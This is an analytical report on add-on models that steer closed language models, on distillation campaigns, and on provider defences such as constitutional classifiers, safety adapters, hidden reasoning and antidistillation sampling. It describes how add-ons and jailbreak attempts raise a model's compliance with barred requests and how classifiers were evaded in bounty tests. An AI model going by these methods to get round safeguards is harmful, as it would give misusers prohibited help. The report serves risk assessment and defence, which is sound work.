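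The comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service, while the agencies' list for DeepSeek, which appeared two months after Sokhansanj's essay, also includes models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Second, volume is a poor measure of value, because a few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems could teach a model more than millions of routine ones.

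The same objection applies to the agencies, who infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Campaigns of that scale took a lot of effort, so the companies probably expected a benefit, especially since MiniMax switched so quickly to Anthropic's newest model. But a company may work hard for a modest gain, or to save time on something it could have done itself.

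A 2023 study cited by Morris and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the size of the gain. It found that models trained to imitate a stronger one picked up its style but not its knowledge or accuracy. That result may not apply to the 2026 campaigns, in which companies allegedly collected worked reasoning and used closed models as graders. A grader can help a student model improve without giving it any text to imitate.

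A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the outcome. American researchers could run the test at a smaller scale with an open-weight student model. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities in particular, and whether models anyone can already download would provide the same help.

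Even some American officials describe the copies as inferior. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 White House memo that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. AP reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese developers "can never get ahead" by distilling. These statements are compatible with the agencies' claim, since a company could depend heavily on distillation and still remain behind.

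### Whether copies keep safeguards

Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its post reports no test of this, but there are good reasons to expect that at least some safeguards would be lost. Filters and account checks are not part of the model, so training on its answers cannot copy them. A distilled model learns refusals only if they appear in its training data. Someone who collects millions of solutions to programming problems will collect few refusals, and may delete those.

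Kratsios makes a stronger claim, that distillation allows foreign companies to remove protections deliberately. The protections in his memo include "security protocols" but also mechanisms that keep a model's answers ideologically neutral and truthful, which have little to do with weapons. In a case relevant to this second kind of protection, Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude for inoffensive versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid such topics, in which case DeepSeek was using distillation to add restrictions of its own.

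A copy's safeguards therefore depend mostly on what its developer does after distillation. Thorough refusal training could make the copy safe even if the distilled data contained no refusals. Without that training, a model would be unsafe even if it had not been distilled from another. Isolating the effect of distillation would require comparing otherwise similar models trained with and without distilled data, both before and after refusal training. Sokhansanj lists the transfer or loss of safeguards among the topics the government should study before adopting stronger measures.

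## How much risk an add-on model adds

Someone who misuses a closed model with an add-on usually had other options. An add-on can therefore work well and still pose little added, or marginal, risk.

### Measuring against the alternatives

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defined marginal risk for open-weight models in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Under this definition, a risk from releasing weights is marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights that are already public.

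For an add-on, the alternatives are plain prompting, the provider's own fine-tuning service and an open-weight model without safeguards. If U is the harmful help that a particular person gets from a route for a given amount of money and effort, then

added risk = max(0, U_add-on − max(U_prompting, U_fine-tuning, U_open)).

Suppose evaluators score harmful help from 0 to 100, and fine-tuning isn't available. A person gets 20 by prompting a closed model, 50 by using an add-on with it, and 60 from an open-weight model without safeguards. The add-on more than doubles the closed model's score, but its added risk is zero because the person could get more help from the open-weight model. If the open-weight model scored only 30, the add-on would add 20. If the person wants a secret available only from one closed model, such as a business's system prompt, the open-weight model scores zero.

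NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate. If each new add-on made misuse 10% more effective than the one before, each release would look minor, but ten releases would make misuse about 2.6 times as effective.

The idea is now a common test for open-weight releases. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of it. That August, OpenAI applied it to its open-weight gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave extra weight to "differential harm" because OpenAI could do little once the models were released. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse and compared it with existing models, including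 three open-weight rivals that they left unmodified. This could overstate the risk gpt-oss added, since someone planning misuse could fine-tune the rivals too.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that scrutiny of a model should depend on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in light rules for models that trail the leaders. Tse, Galeev and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

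The right baseline for judging the risk an add-on model adds is the closed model with its safeguards on, not the closed model's full abilities, because a misuser can't use all of them. NTIA says the protections available to closed models might add significant safety, but that little is known about how well different safeguards work.

### Four routes open to a misuser

| Route | Access needed | Main costs | Limit on capability | Who can stop it |
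|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | An account | Requests and the user's own time | What the closed model will write with its safeguards on | The provider |
| Add-on model | An account, and for some add-ons token probabilities | Building or obtaining the add-on, plus extra requests | The closed model's ability, less what safeguards block and the add-on gets wrong | The provider |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | An account with a provider that sells it | Training fees and examples | The ability of the models the provider lets customers tune | The provider, before or after training |
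| Open-weight model without safeguards | A copy of the weights | Computing | The ability of the best open-weight model the user can run | A hosting company, but nobody if the user runs it privately |

A skilled attacker has limited room to gain from an add-on model because plain prompting already often works. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts, so even a perfect add-on could at most double their success rate. An unskilled person starts from a lower rate and could gain more.

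Fine-tuning gives the provider the most control, because the provider receives the training data and can refuse the job. Customers can still use it to weaken a closed model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues and NTIA note. For customers who can no longer buy fine-tuning, an add-on's added risk stays the same or rises, because there is one fewer alternative to compare it with.

A misuser who chooses an open-weight model escapes the provider's control but gives up some capability. Tse and colleagues report that users can often remove current safeguards with a little further training. NTIA notes that people who have downloaded the weights can share them even after the original site deletes them. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Large models are easier to stop than small ones because they more often run in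 commercial data centres, which can receive legal takedown requests.

### How far open models lag behind

The further open-weight models trail closed ones, the more a misuser could gain by steering a closed model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to exceed the earlier leading model's.

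The average difference was 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates vary with the task:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summer 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
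| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the two autumn figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that the cyber lag was previously between six and ten months and has since shrunk. The general lag measured by Epoch grew slightly between its two reports. These results don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different abilities and periods.

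Epoch says its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. This may be because their developers tune them harder for public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The post also cautions that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose copies may perform worse than the originals, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

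Epoch's other reason is that companies don't release some of their best closed models. This matters less for add-ons, because someone who wants to misuse a model can't attach an add-on to one that isn't available.

For some dangerous abilities, the gap may be much smaller than the index suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biology knowledge on which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model in August 2025. Other leading open-weight models scored similarly. On that test, a misuser would have gained very little by getting the closed model to cooperate instead of retraining an open one. Epoch reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000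 each.

### When an add-on matters more, and when less

If open-weight models catch up within a few months, a successful add-on mainly gives a misuser earlier access to similar abilities, which can still be serious. AISI describes the lag in cyber ability as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An add-on that reliably got prohibited help from a closed model would shorten or end that period. AISI reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, so a few months' head start may now matter more than it used to.

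The argument that open-weight models make add-ons unimportant also depends on developers continuing to publish open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line for danger. If developers do that, open-weight models will stop improving in the areas where misuse is most harmful, and add-ons for closed models will become more attractive.

Reuse of an add-on could matter as much as the capability gap. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They stress that a capable group can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. A shared add-on could spread in the same way, and could even reach more people than the largest open-weight models. Those models take substantial computing power and expertise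 to run, while a selector can be very small because the closed model's provider supplies most of the computing.

But unlike an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, an add-on depends on the closed model. Users still need accounts, and the provider can change the model underneath the add-on. If the add-on is shared publicly, the provider can also download it and use it to test the model's safeguards. Some add-ons transfer to new models, but the transfers were measured on harmless tasks, and the gains sometimes almost disappeared.

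Safeguards that check the answer can also cancel much of an add-on's effect. Suppose a closed model complies with 5% of barred requests, an add-on raises this to 40%, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers. The share of barred requests that produce a harmful answer despite the filter then rises eightfold, but only from 0.25% to 2%. If the attempts are independent, a user with the add-on has a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer in 50 tries. On average, the filter would also block 19 answers from that account, which should be enough to attract the provider's attention. With a weaker filter or no account monitoring, the same add-on would be far more dangerous.

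### When developers dismiss misuse of their own methods

Some researchers argue that misusing their steering methods would have little value. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) steer a model by adjusting the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They make small changes to the embeddings, measure how toxic the resulting text is, and then move the numbers in the direction that lowers toxicity. They tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 63.9% to 0.3%.

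The paper's impact statement acknowledges that someone could run the method in reverse to produce toxic text. It argues that this wouldn't have "meaningful malicious utility", because the method is aimed at pretrained models that only continue a text. This argument is convincing for the four models tested. None had undergone safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome, and GPT-2 already produced toxic text for nearly two thirds of the prompts.

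However, the argument depends on which models they tested. The paper calls the method "fully model-agnostic", so it may also work on a model with refusal training, where a misuser would have more to gain. A better reason not to worry about closed models is that their APIs normally accept text, not embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias found that the adjusted embeddings always translated back into the original prompt, so a user can't send the adjustment as text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can supply embeddings directly, but can already retrain the model's weights.

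The same access argument applies to *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to create offensive content but don't estimate how much the method would help. Neither method is a good guide to the risk from selectors and controllers, which work with the ordinary text that closed models accept and return.

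### The missing comparison

*BBOX-ADAPTER* and *Matryoshka* measured performance only on useful tasks, so they can't settle how much risk add-ons add.

A direct test would send the same prohibited requests to the same closed model with and without the add-on, with the same number of queries and all the provider's safeguards on. If a selector chooses among 15 answers, it should be compared with a person who draws 15 answers and reads them, so that both have the same chance of having a useful answer to choose from. The selector would only save reading time for someone who can recognise a good answer, but it could add a lot for someone who can't.

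For a person who builds an add-on, the budget should include the requests used to train it. For someone who downloads a finished add-on, the budget should cover only its use. These are separate results, and the second measures the danger of reuse. An untrained version of the add-on would make a useful third condition, since an untrained controller accounted for the whole gain on one of *Matryoshka*'s tasks.

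Evaluators should score how useful the answers are as well as count refusals. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 prohibited requests without the add-on, and experts judge 4 of the answers useful. With the add-on it answers 30, but still only 4 are useful. The refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 70% without helping the misuser. The experts should not know which answers were produced with the add-on. The scorer should also be different from the one used to train the add-on. Saglam and Kalogerias took a version of this precaution when they checked their toxicity results with a second scoring tool.

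The test would also need to be fairly large, because with 200 separate requests in each condition, a rise in useful answers from 5% to 10% would be barely distinguishable from chance. To measure added risk, evaluators would then have to give the same tasks to the best available open-weight model without safeguards and, where the provider sells fine-tuning, to a fine-tuned closed model. Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss is a partial precedent. It compared harmful capabilities with those of existing alternatives, but it studied changes to a model's weights rather than an add-on outside a closed model.

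## What providers can do to protect closed models

The provider of a closed model can check the account behind a request, filter the request, and then change, stop or mark the answer before sending it. Researchers have tested several of these defences against human attackers, automated attacks and distillation, but none of the tests described here used a trained selector or controller. Judgements about how well the defences would work against add-ons are therefore inferred from how each defence works.

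### Accounts and traffic

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American providers to look for suspicious accounts first. Help Net Security lists the warning signs, including nonstop use without human pauses, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost at once, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks. Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

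Monitoring mainly hinders distillation and the training of add-ons, because both take thousands of similar requests. A selector that draws 15 candidates for each question is also slightly noticeable, but a controller needs no extra requests once it has been trained.

Nobody has published a figure for how well identity checks work on their own, and Anthropic concedes that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, a new one replaces it. U.S. agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that their advisory doesn't specify who would organise this sharing among competitors or what legal protection they would need.

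These protections reduce honest customers' privacy and convenience somewhat. Providers may also suspect honest customers of misuse, because a company that translates documents overnight sends requests at all hours, as an attacker might.

### Filters on requests

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired Claude with two classifiers, one that checks the request and one that checks the answer as Claude writes it.

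The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The example constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds, a program adds translated and reworded versions, and the classifiers train on the results. Without the permitted examples, they would block too many harmless chemistry questions. To cover a new danger, the provider edits the list and generates new examples.

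Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype classifier by inviting 405 people to try to get past it. They offered up to $15,000 for finding one method that would get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

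The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more lenient version that needed less computing, to guard against chemical weapons requests, and tested it automatically on attack methods that weren't in its training data. Claude refused over 95% of the attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals on Anthropic's chat service rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 requests, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. These increases were measured on the later version, not on the prototype that human attackers tested.

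Filters on requests should work quite well against selectors, because a selector doesn't change the request, so the filter receives it in plain form. They can also check a controller's guidance, though it may look harmless. However, these classifiers cover weapons, while Sun, Li and their colleagues warned mainly of toxic text. Filtering toxic text would need a different constitution, and the results for weapons don't show how well that would work.

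### An adapter that strengthens safeguards

A request that passes the filter reaches the model, where the provider can use a weight adapter of its own. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained adapters that make a model harder to misuse. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents, either conversations or stories, in which an AI follows Anthropic's published principles for Claude in difficult situations. A second collection of similar size followed a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical principles. They trained a LoRA adapter on each collection and subtracted one from the other:

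ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K.

Here C stands for the collection based on principles and K for the control collection. The subtraction removes what both taught, such as style and format. The provider then runs the model with the weights W + αΔW, where α sets the strength, much as it does in proxy-tuning. (Lowet and Kurzeja built a second version that changes the model's internal activations instead of its weights.)

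The adapters helped against attacks even though neither collection contained harmful requests. Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, resisted attacks spread over several messages about 30 percentage points more often with an adapter than without one. Without the subtraction, the gain was about 15 points. The control adapters alone made the model easier to attack, although their training text was harmless.

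Two of the other attacks resemble add-ons. In one, the attacker tries many random variants of a request, relying on repeated chances as a selector does. Against this attack, the adapters did about as well as a plain safety instruction in the prompt. In the other, a language model rewrites the request after each failure, as a controller might, and the subtracted adapters did better than the instruction. The instruction stopped working when a long stretch of harmless text separated it from the attack, but the adapters, which act on every token, kept working.

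At the standard strength, α = 1, the model refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. The test requests were ones that a cautious model could mistake for harmful, so ordinary customers would notice a smaller change. Coding and tool-use scores also fell, while general knowledge and mathematics scores barely dropped. A provider could limit these side effects by raising α only in sessions that its monitoring has flagged. Customers in those sessions could continue with harmless work, whereas a filter would end the conversation.

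These tests are limited evidence about commercial closed models. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and less consistent in the other three model families. Lowet and Kurzeja also assume that the defender runs the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the adapter out.

### Token probabilities and visible reasoning

Withholding token probabilities stops IPA, CombLM and proxy-tuning as published and makes a model's hidden details harder to recover, but it does nothing against selectors, controllers or distillation from finished text. It also deprives developers of a measure of the model's confidence, and auditors can no longer use the signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in the logits.

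Providers have also begun to hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry paper, counts copying this reasoning among the most urgent forms of distillation, because a student model trained on worked steps can learn the method as well as the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show the reasoning in full, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*.

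Hiding a model's reasoning may also make selectors less useful. Sun and colleagues' selector chose among reasoning steps, but if those steps are hidden, a selector can choose only among the model's conclusions.

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported that its new protections for Claude's reasoning had cut the number of reasoning tokens copiers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This was the first large measured effect reported for such protections. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures: limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for repeat offenders, such as bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate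 is below 0.1% and that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

These figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers found a method that Anthropic doesn't recognise, the measured drop in extraction would be larger than the real one. The figures also leave out finished answers, which copiers can still collect and train on.

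When a provider hides a model's reasoning, legitimate users can no longer check how the model reached its answer, and some researchers lose material for their work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning soon after it had started, probably for fear of distillation, and that prominent early research had used that reasoning.

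### Filters on answers

The 2025 output classifier estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer when the estimate passed a threshold. It checked only the answer, while a separate input classifier checked only the request, so they could miss harmful text whose meaning depended on both. Attacks that used disguised text often made the model's answers worse. On a hard science test, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

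Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more reliable but took 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. They then reduced the computing needed by checking in two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

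Human attackers tested each system with questions about the same four kinds of weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing, compared with the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
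| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving in compute for their final system, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair, the saving is about 29-fold. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 2,000. They contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%.

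The gain in security is less certain. At the older pair's rate, attackers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage system without a probe had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme later beat it with considerable effort and automated tools.

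An output filter checks the answer no matter what produced it, so it also applies to answers obtained with an add-on. A selector can choose only from answers that pass the filter, and a controller has to guide the model to an answer that passes. The output of an add-on that changes token probabilities is harder to filter, because the closed model supplies probabilities for one token at a time and the user's program assembles the text. The provider would have to check the growing text in each new request.

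None of this hinders distillation much, because a solution to a programming problem is harmless in itself, even if the reader plans to train a model on it.

### Answers that teach badly

A provider can make distillation less rewarding by changing its model's answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts the closed model's word choices so that its answers remain useful to readers but harm a model trained on them.

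The provider doesn't know which student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It first works out in which direction the proxy's weights would have to move for the proxy to do worse on a set of test problems. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights slightly that way. If ε is the size of the step, the method gives each possible next token y the score

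d(y) = [log p_worse(y) − log p_proxy(y)] / ε.

A token gets a high score if the worsened proxy likes it more than the original does. Training on a token makes it more likely, so training on high-scoring tokens pulls a student towards the worsened version. The provider then draws each token from

p_sent(y) = p_closed(y) × exp(λ d(y)) / Z,

where λ sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This is the formula for ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 1.)

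Suppose the closed model would continue a solution with "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time. If λd is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "hence", the probabilities become 43% and 57%. Either word can continue a correct solution, so the change doesn't make the solution less useful to the reader.

The formula has the same form as proxy-tuning's, except that here the provider steers its own model. The method requires running the proxy twice for every token.

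Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The proxy and the student came from different developers, so the provider doesn't need to guess the copier's model exactly. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while the student ended up worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's answers more random harmed the student as much only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

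Distillation defences still make the protected model, the teacher, much less accurate. In tests on school mathematics, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that reducing the student's accuracy by about 40% also reduced the teacher's by 20%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% accuracy makes three times as many mistakes, and few customers would pay for that. The protection also may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes, from tests that included very small models, that further training by reinforcement learning undoes such defences.

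### What the advisory recommends

The agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers, because altered answers can harm everyone who reads them. According to Help Net Security, a provider can vary its answers, reach correct information by different lines of reasoning, write in an inconsistent style or reason in less depth. It can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the answers, also without telling the recipients.

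Some of these measures would harm honest customers much more than others. A weaker model may give them wrong answers, which is worse than giving them correct answers reached by an unusual route.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* reports that Google's threat researchers described campaigns of more than 100 million prompts in September 2026 and said Google had made the answers those campaigns collected less useful.

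The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. In its usual form, the technique limits how much any single training record can influence those outputs. It therefore protects better against leaks of memorised text than against the copying of a skill, which a model learns from thousands of records. Stronger noise makes answers less accurate, so the agencies propose combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring.

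Silently switching users to a weaker model would probably do little to stop add-ons, because the advisors that Asawa and colleagues trained with weaker models still helped stronger ones.

### The wrongly suspected customer

Silent measures are dangerous because detectors wrongly flag some honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 200 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 180 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. If copiers instead hold 24,000 of the accounts, which is the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February, the detector flags 21,600 copiers and still about 1,000 honest customers. The provider can trust a flag in the second case, but silent measures would still harm about as many honest customers.

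SecureWorld warns that a copier is hard to tell from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark. Anyone training an add-on for a legitimate purpose could also fall under suspicion. If the provider silently moves a customer to a weaker model, the customer doesn't get the product it paid for, and it can't appeal because it doesn't know about the switch. A hospital testing whether the model can summarise records, for example, may reject a model it never tested. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, honest heavy users may wonder whether a bad answer is normal for the model or a punishment.

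The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This protects evaluators the provider knows, but a researcher with an ordinary account could still publish results for the wrong model. It is also unclear how sure a provider should be before it acts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while CyberInsider describes degraded answers as a measure for high-confidence cases.

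In at least one case, Anthropic has chosen to tell users when a safeguard affects their requests. Its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, quoted in the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, says that Claude Opus 4.8 takes over requests that the classifiers identify as distillation, and that users "will be informed whenever this occurs". Techzine claims that Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful to suspected copiers in secret, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement. The essay also criticizes Anthropic for leaving another safeguard, on frontier model development, out of the announcement and describing it only in the system card, its technical report on the model.

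Telling a copier that a weaker model has answered reveals that the provider has detected the copying, and the copier can then change accounts. The agencies recommend silence for that reason. Silence is most useful against experienced copiers, but they may discover the change anyway by comparing answers across accounts. The advisory says that these companies run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Honest customers usually have no such checks. A reasonable compromise would be to limit silent changes to confirmed cases, after a person has reviewed the account, and to tell everyone else when a weaker model has answered.

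### Fingerprints that show copying later

A provider that can't prevent copying can try to prove it happened by building a faint statistical mark into its model's answers. The provider secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one of them. A student model trained on many such answers may pick up the same preference. If an unrelated model uses the favoured half 50% of the time and tokens are independent, a suspected copy that uses it for 52% of 10,000 tokens shows a difference that would arise by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

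A strong match with such a mark would support a provider's accusation of copying, but would not prove by itself who collected the closed model's answers or how. People post those answers on the web, so another developer could pick up the mark by accident. The mark may also fade if a developer trains the copy further.

The signature in a model's logits can't reveal distillation, because a student model has its own final layer and so its own signature. Anthropic's "behavioral fingerprinting" can't identify a copy either, because it detects suspicious traffic. The Tribune reports that Anthropic claims queries to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Claude. If a company forwards questions like that, a mark in Claude's answers would appear directly in the replies, because no training would have weakened it.

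A faint enough watermark barely affects customers, but it does not prevent misuse. It is also no use against selectors or controllers, which leave no copied model to examine.

### Which defences hinder which add-ons

The ratings below are inferences from how the defences work, and the ones for filters apply only to topics that the filters cover.

| Defence | Add-on that changes token probabilities | Selector | Controller | Extraction and copying |
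|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and monitoring | Little, if its user trained it on a public model | Some, because it draws many candidates | Some in training, little in use | Some, but resellers replace banned accounts |
| Filters on requests | Some, by checking the growing text | Strong, because the request is in plain form | Some, because guidance can look harmless | Some, where a filter recognises extraction attempts |
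| Safety adapter run by the provider | Some, because the add-on has more to overrule | Some, because fewer harmful candidates appear | Some, judging by the attack that rewrites requests | None against distillation |
| Withholding token probabilities | Strong, because published methods need them | None | None | Makes hidden details costlier to recover |
| Hiding the reasoning | Little | Some, because it can't choose among the steps | Little | Strong for reasoning, little for finished answers |
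| Filters on answers | Little, because the user's program assembles the text | Strong | Strong | Little against distillation |
| Altered answers or a weaker model | Little, except when distilling a stand-in | Little | Little | Some, but further training may undo it |
| Fingerprints | None | None | None | Evidence after the event |

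## How add-on components are published and hosted

A provider can act only on the traffic that reaches its model. Before that, add-on developers decide what to publish, and model hubs decide what to host. Most of the evidence about hubs concerns weight adapters and complete models that run on open weights, many of them image generators, so only some of it applies to selectors and controllers for closed models.

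### What researchers publish

Sun and colleagues described the risks of their selector in an impact statement but left the protections to "future studies". They published the code on GitHub. It trains a selector towards whatever examples the user supplies, so the part that matters most for misuse became public before any protection existed.

Providers and other researchers can learn from an impact statement what to test, but the statement doesn't prevent misuse. Researchers who want to do more can attach a research licence, withhold the trained weights (the checkpoint), or warn the affected company before they publish. A research licence permits study and forbids some other uses. It gives the researcher grounds to demand that a hub remove a copy, but an anonymous user who ignores it risks little. Withholding the checkpoint forces others to repeat the training.

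Warning the affected company before publishing is called coordinated disclosure. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI and Google, which then changed their APIs. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Customization under Fire*, 2026) also told the affected hubs about weaknesses in their review process for image adapters.

Disclosure suits add-ons for closed models especially well, because the provider can change the model or its filters for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a repaired version but can't repair the copies that people already have.

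### Files as dual-use objects

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, plan a more cautious release than Sun and colleagues, though for a different kind of component. They use a safety-trained open-weight model to compute a "direction", a pattern in the model's internal numbers associated with refusing harmful requests. They package it as a small weight adapter that restores some of the caution lost through other developers' fine-tuning.

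The same file could also weaken refusals if someone applied it differently, so Han and Takahashi want developers to treat such files as "controlled dual-use objects". If a venue accepts their paper, they intend to disclose their work in stages, starting with the code, the testing programs and the scripts behind their figures. They would release the direction files later, after a misuse review and with a statement of what the files are not for.

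Han and Takahashi's file contains information about refusals that a misuser could exploit, so withholding it keeps that information from them. The same plan would not have reduced the risk described in *BBOX-ADAPTER*. Sun and colleagues' selectors learned only to recognise good answers, and the misuse the paper describes would start from the training code. To reduce that risk, they would have had to withhold the code, which would have made their results harder for other researchers to check.

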